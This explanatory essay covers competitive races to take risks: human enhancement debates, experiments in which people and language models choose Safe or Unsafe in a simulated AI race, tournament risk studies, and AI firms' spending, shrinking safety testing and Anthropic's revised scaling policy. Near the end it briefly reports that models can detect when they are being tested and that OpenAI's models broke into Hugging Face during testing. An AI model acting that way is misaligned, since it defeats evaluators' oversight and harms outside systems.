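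The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) that people could come to regret even enhancements with absolute benefits. He asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as mobile phones and people could not replace the ones they had. Genes chosen for an embryo are fixed for life, and a brain implant may work properly only if a child receives it while the brain is still developing. The result would be what Sparrow calls an "enhanced rat race", in which each group of young adults outperforms everyone a few years older. People's peak relative to others, which now lasts perhaps 20 to 30 years, might shrink to two or three.

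Parents would have to decide when to buy an enhancement for their children. The longer they waited, the better the enhancement they could buy, but if they waited too long, the child would miss out altogether. Some fear this would divide the world into haves and have-nots, and Sandberg replies that he expects prices to fall and new technology to spread quickly. Sparrow answers that the price of the latest model tends to stay high even as older ones get cheaper.

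Once such a race has settled down, people need not rank lower over a lifetime than they do now. Each cohort spends some years ahead of its elders and some behind its juniors, and when one person loses a place, another gains it. The damage comes from making so much depend on a few years in one's early twenties, and from the envy and regret afterwards. People who were already adults when the race began would never get their turn at the top.

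Sparrow's argument depends on the pace of progress. If enhancements improved only over decades, people would become obsolete about as gradually as they do now. He therefore suggests judging each kind of enhancement separately rather than banning them all. Where the danger is real, he argues, a majority may restrict everyone's access to preserve the freedom not to enhance. Someone might buy an enhancement if it were on sale and still prefer that nobody could buy it, and lawmakers have to decide which of these choices people get to make.

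### Pressure without a competitor

People may also modify their bodies to be accepted, without trying to outrank anyone. The political philosopher Clare Chambers calls for a society in which an unmodified body is allowed to be good enough. In a conversation with Brian Earp, *Can Our Bodies Ever Be Good Enough?* (2023), she cites a large study in which 70 per cent of women felt pressure from the media to have a perfect body and two-thirds of men felt ashamed of theirs. She argues that the standards behind this pressure often reflect existing inequalities of sex, race, age and class. For example, Black people who straighten their hair may be responding to a racist idea of beauty.

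Chambers accepts that people have a right to change their bodies. She also denies that any individual has a duty to resist the pressure, because giving up the benefits of fitting in is too much to ask. In the ten-worker example, a worker who refuses the implant after the other nine have had it gives up $25,000 and leaves each of the others only $5,000 better off.

She objects to the pressure rather than to any particular procedure, which suggests reducing the rewards for rank, a remedy libertarians could accept more easily than a ban. If each place in the ranking were worth $4,000 instead of $10,000, the implant would bring in $18,000 and cost $20,000, and none of the ten workers would want it to improve their rank. An employer could achieve this by making pay more equal, but changing what a whole society admires is much harder.

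Sandberg is more optimistic about the pressure to conform. He expects some people to refuse any popular modification because they want to be different, and thinks a society that values diversity will respect them. In a survey he cites, between 35 and 54 per cent of students were willing to enhance traits such as memory, wakefulness or language ability, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. However, the students did not yet have enhanced classmates to compete with, and might answer differently if they did.

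### Why a ban might not hold

William Gardner argued in 1995 that a ban on genetic enhancement would be unstable. Parents compete to raise able children, and countries compete for skilled workers. Once a few break the ban, those who obey it begin to fall behind and have less reason to support it, so more defect and the ban may collapse. As Michael Haiden recounts in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies* (2022), Gardner also thought researchers could discover an enhancement by accident, for example if a new migraine treatment turned out to sharpen memory.

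Gardner's collapse requires the temptation to grow as others give in. It does not grow for the ten workers, because the implant is worth $45,000 to each of them however many others have it. It would grow if the worker in last place also lost their job. A worker who refused the implant would have a one-in-ten chance of being last if nobody else had it, but would certainly be last if the other nine did.

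Robert and Baylis (2004) give a different explanation in *The inevitability of genetic enhancement technologies*. They find some ethical objections to genetic enhancement persuasive, but think these will not stop it because people see themselves as masters of humanity's evolutionary future. Haiden groups them with Gardner as writers who expect competition to override ethics. The difference in explanation matters for policy, because penalties can change what competitors gain by cheating but have little effect on a worldview. According to Haiden, Robert and Baylis think many of the objections call for caution instead of a ban, and still want rules on how people use the technology.

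Haiden considers rivalry between states the strongest pressure. A government can police its own citizens, but no authority can police governments, so a national regulator has reason to let its population enhance in secret. He imagines ethicists in two hostile countries who promise each other that they will sabotage their governments' plans for fearless, unfeeling soldiers. Even if both groups are sincere, one may fail while the other succeeds, leaving the successful group's country defenceless.

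Haiden finds little reassurance in nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack invites retaliation, while a country that enhances its workers has committed no act of war and may seem only to be investing in education. He expects countries behind in the technology to sign a treaty and those ahead to stay out. Even democracies, which rarely fight each other, compete for trade. Haiden concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement effectively, and that philosophers should help build the international solidarity it would need.

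This argument is strong for enhancements that would quickly strengthen an army or an economy. Genetic enhancement would take longer, because an embryo edited today will not join a workforce or an army for about 18 years. Rivals would have time to see whether the programme worked, although a country that waited for proof would then be 18 years behind. Haiden accepts that not every enhancement would matter enough to threaten a state's power or wealth.

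### Black markets and regulated access

A ban can also drive people to illegal suppliers, whom no one inspects. The risk depends on the technology. Pills are easy to hide, and Haiden cites Peter Singer's remark that so many leading Tour de France cyclists have used drugs that one may doubt whether anyone can compete without them. Implants and edited embryos are harder to supply illegally because, as Sparrow points out, they require surgeons and other professionals whom the state already licenses. Patients can still travel to a country with looser laws, as Parrish did.

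A ban that some people evade may still be worth having. If one of the ten workers gets the implant illegally, the other nine earn $40,000 each. That is less than the $45,000 they would earn under perfect enforcement, but more than the $25,000 they would have if everyone got the implant. Enforcement does not have to catch every offender. A worker gains $25,000 by breaking the ban, so a one-in-three chance of a $90,000 fine would deter a worker who cared only about money. These figures leave out any injuries from illegal surgery, which could make the ban worse than no ban.

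Regulated access is the main alternative to a ban. A regulator can require proof of safety, and a government can pay for people who could not otherwise afford the treatment. This deals well with fraud, injury and unequal access, and keeps the choice legal for people who want an enhancement for its own sake. But it does not solve the workers' problem, because even if the state pays for the implants, the ten workers still fund them through their taxes, and anyone who refuses still comes last.

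Refusing enhancement can leave people worse off even without a wasteful race. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (2025), Greg Bognar imagines a liberal state where genetic enhancements are safe, affordable, voluntary and clearly beneficial. Many citizens refuse the enhancements because they distrust the government, the scientists and the companies. The state respects everyone's choice, but over time the descendants of those who refused, who had no say in the decision, become less healthy and less prosperous than the descendants of those who accepted.

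### Whether enhancement is inevitable

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that somebody will eventually use it, or that nearly everybody will. The first claim is plausible for any enhancement that works and is not too expensive, since it requires only one willing user and one willing supplier. The second requires much more, and Bognar's example gives a reason to doubt it, because many people may distrust even a clearly beneficial enhancement.

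Rubin accepts the force of the arms-race argument, which holds that if we show restraint, others will not, and we will be at their mercy or lose the market to them. But he objects that this shows only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible or undesirable. The argument would also justify releasing information that even some advocates of new technology want withheld. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil, a prominent ally of the transhumanists, joined one of their leading critics in opposing the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Similarly, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, yet hardly anybody concludes that governments should publish the designs and allow free sale of the materials. Rubin adds that restraint becomes more plausible as more people agree on it and enforcement improves.

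His comparison works better as a reply to the claim that imperfect controls are worthless than as a forecast. People support controls on viruses and bombs because they fear mass death, and few would fear a neighbour's sharper memory in the same way. Even Haiden, who is pessimistic, concludes that the uncontrolled spread of enhancement "may not be inevitable", though his remedy is a world state.

The claim that enhancement is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the libertarian defence of it. If competition will force nearly everyone to enhance, few people will choose freely in the way More and Sandberg had in mind. A libertarian can answer that pressure from rivals is not coercion, but Rubin expects the law to enforce some of it. If most parents enhanced their children, courts might come to treat refusing as neglect, as they can already treat refusing a child's blood transfusion.

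Sparrow observes that claims of inevitability often come with requests for public money or looser rules. Governments already influence which technologies are developed by funding some research and forbidding some experiments. If no one can develop an enhancement without a grant and a change in the law, a government can still delay it.

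## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Whether competition forces people to take risks, with their own bodies or with a dangerous technology, depends on how they respond to rivals. Researchers can study this by paying volunteers to compete in a simulated race and recording when they choose speed over safety.

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which was based on Han and colleagues' earlier model of developers who copy successful rivals. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant played one race against an anonymous partner, and both were told to imagine that they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy".

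### How the race worked

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 points more whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

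Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

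Unsafe was tempting even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. If the rival always plays Safe in a nine-round race, a player who does the same shares the prize and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once takes a 10 per cent risk to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. The expected score is then about 99 points.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their main predictions so that they could not later present a chance pattern as one they had predicted. They predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

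From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a true difference of several percentage points, but probably not a large one. Before the race, the researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking each participant to choose one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often people chose Unsafe.

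Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent condition after noticing that many participants opened with an Unsafe choice and then responded to their rivals. Unsafe play was more common in this condition than in the other two, at 64.0 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they ran the three conditions on different dates, and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, against 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was not significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

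### Following a rival and falling behind

The paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not registered in advance. They used 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe choice varied with what had just happened.

The clearest pattern was that participants tended to follow their rivals. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.84. A participant who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would choose it 65 per cent of the time. The p-value was 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern. (Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.)

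The estimate may still overstate how strongly people reacted. A reckless participant might provoke the rival into choosing Unsafe and then choose Unsafe again out of habit, which would look like a response to the rival. Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, which lowers the coefficient to 0.282, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.057). But the researchers paired people at random, so partners' shared level probably came partly from influencing each other, and the lower figure may understate the reaction.

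There is less evidence that falling behind made people reckless. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the participant's first-round choice in the regression, the effect was smaller and not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. A simpler regression that assumes a lead has the same effect in every situation finds no clear effect.

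A participant who was behind could also choose Unsafe without being afraid of losing. Losers could not suffer a setback, so somebody with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. The data therefore give the paper's title only weak support. They also cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe play, because every participant faced one rival for the same prize, and there was no comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize.

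### A model with four strategies

Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to find out which simple strategies could produce this behaviour. Simulated players use one of four:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which opens with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

The players tend to adopt strategies that earn more, and now and then they switch at random.

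If players reliably adopt the better strategy, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the copying strategy that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 90. At 90 per cent, a player does better by losing to an opponent who always plays Unsafe than by tying with them. A Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind this opponent for the whole race, is never in danger and earns about 17 points on average. A player who matched the opponent from the start would tie, face the setback and expect only about 7.

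In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model and calculated that Unsafe choices should fall from 98 to 2 per cent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Among the human participants, the share of Unsafe choices hardly changed.

To fit the model to the experiment, Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak. In the fitted model, a player who compares strategies with somebody earning 50 points more switches only 62 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. The model does produce more Unsafe play at low risk, as in the data. However, it had only three medians to match, one for each risk level, and Domingos and Han had drawn on the same data to choose which strategies to include. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model adds no evidence about the effect of falling behind.

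### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, reported an experiment in which seven large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, played the game. Each model played 30 two-player races against copies of itself. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human figure of 56 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

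The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the people in the experiment and five of the models. The figures for people start from the second round, while those for the models cover whole races.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
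| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk even more sharply than the Gemini models, choosing Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

People varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the records of the first five rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns. The human participants showed all eleven, while every Opus 5 record fell into one of two. The best predictor of the next choice was the rival's last move for people and Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5 nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

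Pham and colleagues also varied the prompt's description of the company's executive across six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' taste for gambling, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how human managers would behave. But they suggest that a company that let AI agents make such decisions could greatly change the agents' behaviour by altering their instructions.

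It is also unclear how well some of the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22 per cent of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices also changed from zero to as much as a third when the same game was told as a different story. Stronger models such as Opus 5 may not have these weaknesses, but the study did not show this.

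### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues then extended the race to three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time, respectively.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because the points available changed too. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two companies, 0.33 with three, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. The prompts also grew longer, and the researchers did not run matching races with two companies. The result therefore cannot settle whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, a question on which economic models' predictions differ.

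The larger races also show why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it led and 33 per cent when it was last. When the executive was described as fond of risk, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a side effect of the rules, because companies that often choose Unsafe get ahead, so the leaders include more of the risk-takers. The human data have the same problem, since nobody assigned participants their places in the race.

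### Do laggards give up or gamble?

Experiments on patent races tested a similar question much earlier, but their competitors invested to move faster instead of cutting safety. A model by Harris and Vickers, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), predicts that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Zizzo tested this in *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) and found only limited support. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap in the way the model predicted. Tied competitors did invest more near the end of the race.

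In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned players their starting positions so that differences between leaders and followers would not merely reflect earlier effort. Players chose no, low or high investment in each period and could learn from a rival's research if both invested. Tied players invested most, leaders less and followers least. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which increasing competition made evenly matched firms invest more and laggards invest less.

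People who are behind behave differently when they can catch up by gambling. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012), Norwegian students competed in groups of three over nine rounds. In each round they received 100 units of play money and could bet any part of it on a lottery. Whoever had the most at the end won 600 kroner, about $108 at the time, and the other two got only a small fee for taking part. When the students could change their bets every round, leaders bet 47 units on average and those behind bet 68.

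The difference makes sense because a follower in a patent race pays for extra effort even if it fails, while a student who was going to lose anyway had nothing to lose by gambling the play money. A company that has fallen behind in AI may be in both positions, unable to afford more computers but still able to release a product with less testing. Evidence that laggards invest less therefore doesn't show that they will be careful.

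Professional athletes, who compete for much more than students do, show a similar but more complicated pattern. Weightlifters announce in advance how much they will try to lift, which shows researchers how much risk they intend to take. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that competitors just behind the leaders took more risk. In an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking peaked at sixth place, and athletes ranked below that were more cautious again. People seem to take more risk when they still have something to win, not simply because they are behind.

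The effect of being behind may also depend on whether rivals face the same risks. In a two-person experiment, Nieken and Sliwka (*Risk-taking tournaments*, 2010) found that risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on how closely the two players' risks were related, mostly as their theory predicted. For example, if the same coin toss decided both players' gambles, the leader could protect the lead by gambling whenever the follower did. AI companies that build on similar methods may share risks in this way.

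### What happens when competition varies

Some of these studies also compared different levels of competition, which Domingos and Han did not. In the 2012 experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy paid another group of students according to their own results alone. Competition raised risk-taking only when students could follow the contest closely. When they could change their bets every round, competitors bet 60 units on average and the others 49. When they had to fix their bets for three rounds at a time, competitors bet slightly less than the others, 55 against 59.

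In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a contest in which nobody had a good reason to take any risk. Each student could bet up to 100 units on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying four times the bet. The student with the most units afterwards won a cash prize. With four contestants, a student who bet nothing while the others gambled would win 51 per cent of the time, whereas a large bet paid off only 20 per cent of the time. Students still bet an average of 18 units against one rival and 37 against three. When they also learned the winner's total after each round, they bet about 50 against three rivals.

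The best strategy was the same throughout, so these differences are good evidence that the form of a contest can make people take senseless risks. But they may partly reflect how much a mistake reduced a student's chance of winning. With one rival, a student who bet nothing beat a gambler 80 per cent of the time, so the advantage of caution was larger and easier to notice.

The closest parallel to trading safety for speed comes from biathlon, in which athletes ski and then shoot. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and risk-taking*, confirmed that athletes who ski faster just before shooting miss more often. Athletes skied faster when more rivals were close, and differences in their attitudes to risk did not explain this. The researchers did not assign rivals at random, but the athletes were experts with much to gain.

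### From volunteers to companies

In Domingos and Han's race, the prize of 100 points was worth £2, and choosing Unsafe earned an extra 3 pence a round. Participants also received £2 for completing the 20-minute study. With so little at stake, some may have chosen carelessly or picked the more exciting option. The larger prizes in the student tournaments and professional sport make it less likely that small stakes explain the whole pattern, but none of these studies shows how people behave when a mistake could ruin a company.

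A setback in the experiment also hurt only the participant who suffered it, so the experiment leaves out the externality that Gan's model treats as a separate cause of speed. Participants might have taken more care if strangers could have been hurt, or less if somebody else had borne part of the loss. Sparing the losers from setbacks is also unrealistic for AI, since a losing company can cause a disaster too.

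Most of the participants were young adults, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and each played a single race without speaking to the other player. Companies, by contrast, can negotiate, and they have boards, lawyers and years of experience with the same rivals. Participants also saw their rival's choice and accumulated risk after every round, while AI companies disclose only part of their safety testing. A company may therefore copy a rival based on a mistaken belief about what that rival is doing.

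The experiment is still a useful check on the theory. It shows that many people will accept a large personal risk during a race, and that models that assume players always find the best strategy can predict people's behaviour badly. It cannot show how often companies will cut safety, or how much competition increases the temptation to do so.

### How to isolate competition

A better experiment would vary how strongly the players compete while keeping the danger, the pay for each round and the instructions the same. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to different ways of dividing the 100 points. The winner would get all 100 in some races and 75 in others, and in the rest each player would get 50 regardless of who was ahead. Both players would face the risk of a setback, so neither could avoid it by losing.

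With equal shares and a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would lower a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 56, so a player interested only in money would always choose Safe. If participants still chose Unsafe half the time, the likely explanation would be confusion or a taste for risk. If they chose Unsafe much more often when the winner took everything, the contest would be the cause of the increase.

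Two further changes would test the exploratory findings. Researchers could have some participants play against a computer that chooses its moves at random, and tell them so. Any difference in their behavior after its Unsafe moves would then be a reaction to those moves. Researchers could also give randomly chosen players a one-step head start, which would separate the effect of being behind from the habits that lead players to fall behind. In another set of races, a setback could cost both players their earnings, to test whether shared danger makes people more careful.

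Given how much participants varied in the existing data, a study would need about 90 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in Unsafe choices. Domingos and Han had 49 to 70 pairs at each risk level. Running the same races with managers from technology companies would show whether professional experience changes the result.

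## What AI companies' money and testing practices show

AI companies compete for far more than the £2 that players competed for in Domingos and Han's race, and critics say that money and rivalry leave the companies too little time for safety work. The companies' accounts, testing schedules and written policies allow a partial check of that claim.

### The sums at stake

Five technology companies together planned to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the third quarter, four of the five had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more cash than their operations brought in.

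| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | Negative |

The companies have also promised to spend much more in future. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's October count of these commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It includes $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started, some for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of this money is not for data centres, and each company reports its commitments differently, so the total is only a rough guide to spending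 on AI.

The specialist AI companies are smaller but depend more on expected growth. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) listed three planned share offerings: SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion, Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Anthropic published its prospectus in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it was in no danger of running out of money soon. But its commitments were about six times its cash, and it can meet them only if it keeps growing or raises more money.

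### What a month's delay costs

Long leases on computing power make it more expensive to delay a new model. Suppose the model would bring in $150 million a month and use $100 million a month of computing power. A company that rents by the month can postpone the expense along with the revenue, so a month of extra testing costs it $50 million in lost profit. A company with a ten-year lease pays the $100 million anyway, so the same delay costs it the full $150 million in revenue.

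That is the worst case, because the company can use the idle computers for something else. If it rented them out for $80 million, the delay would cost $70 million. Morales reports that Meta plans to rent out some of its computing power.

Investors' expectations add a second cost to delay. Anthropic had told investors that its revenue would reach an annual rate of more than $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its $965 billion valuation is about 19 times that, so most of it reflects expected growth. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, delaying all of Anthropic's future profits by a month would lower its value by about $7.6 billion. Holding back a single model would cost less than that if later models came out on time, and more if customers left for a rival.

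The same arithmetic can favour caution. A disaster that ruined the company would cost its owners the whole $965 billion, so they should accept the month's delay if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than 0.8 percentage points. This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus's section on risks is more than four times as long as Meta's was. But a prospectus exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to other people and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

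Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) suggests that whichever company goes public first will find it easier to get chips, data centres and staff. However, OpenAI said in June that its own listing "may be a while" (The Next Web, 2026).

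Investors do not always want companies to go faster. In February 2026, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that shareholders wanted to see returns instead of more investment. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. This pressure from shareholders might slow the building of data centres, but it also gives companies a reason to sell more from their existing ones, which could mean earlier releases.

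### How long testers get

If these pressures squeeze safety work, the time allowed for testing should shrink. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given evaluators only days to test its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also described a loss of resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that evaluators sometimes had less than a week for new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

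OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of "near final" models. When Obsolete, a newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. These answers describe how OpenAI tests but not how long it spends testing. Testing a near-final model lets testers start earlier, but they may miss problems that the last changes introduce. The update also narrowed the policy. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A shorter list of risks may take less time to test.

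The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the drop in testing time if later models were smaller steps. A company that tests one big model a year for six months does 26 weeks of testing. If it instead releases ten smaller updates and tests each for a week, it does only ten weeks, but each update may differ little from a version it has already tested. Automation can also fit more tests into each week. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the number of days alone whether the current tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless" was right.

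In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some outside testers said they had far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with capped use, so they could not run large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, testers have to stay on good terms with them. This gives testers a reason not to complain in public, so the known complaints may understate the problem.

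Testing has also become harder for reasons other than rivalry. Larger tests cost more because they use more computing power. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and they score so highly on older tests that testers learn little from the results. One testing company, asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, found that it would need to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A single AI company with no rivals would still face these problems, but it could wait for testers to solve them.

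The best evidence from a company itself comes from Anthropic (2026), which acknowledged in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Automation does little to help, because people have to do the laboratory work. Anthropic's account shows that development can move faster than testing even at a company that pays for long studies, though it does not confirm that OpenAI cut its tests to days.

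The time testers get before release may also become a worse measure of safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued that a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal tests. A company that gives testers a month before release could therefore still be starting too late.

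### A promise to pause

Written commitments are easier to track than testing times because companies publish the old and new versions. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy setting out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

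On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a new version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will try to promote the second list but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company gave its reasons in the policy and in the February announcement:

- If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do research on the most advanced models.
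- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
- The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that the highest level of protection against theft by foreign states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the government.

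Only the first of these reasons depends on rivals. A monopolist would also have trouble interpreting unclear tests and would need the government's help against foreign spies, but it could respond by waiting. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic put more weight on rivalry, citing "heightened competition" along with a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

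Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the promise because of competition it expected, before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with rivals. A company can weaken a safeguard because it expects its rivals to be reckless, even if they have done nothing reckless.

The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy voluntary and open to revision. But a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is costly, and Anthropic dropped the promise as that time approached. The current policy has the same weakness, since the board can change it and Anthropic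 only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, and it will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution when everyone knows how far along the others are.

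These conditional promises can also help test Anthropic's explanation. If rivals adopt strong safeguards and Anthropic then delays a model to match them, competition was probably a large part of the reason for the change. If Anthropic always finds the evidence about its rivals too weak to justify a delay, the critics' reading will look more plausible.

The October prospectus is consistent with the February change. Although Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown the month before, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out Anthropic slowing down alone. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve what it calls "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI. Because companies can be sued for misleading investors, the prospectus is better evidence of Anthropic's plans than an interview. But lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable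 threat to the business, so the warning may exaggerate how certain Anthropic is that it would lose.

### Evidence of restraint

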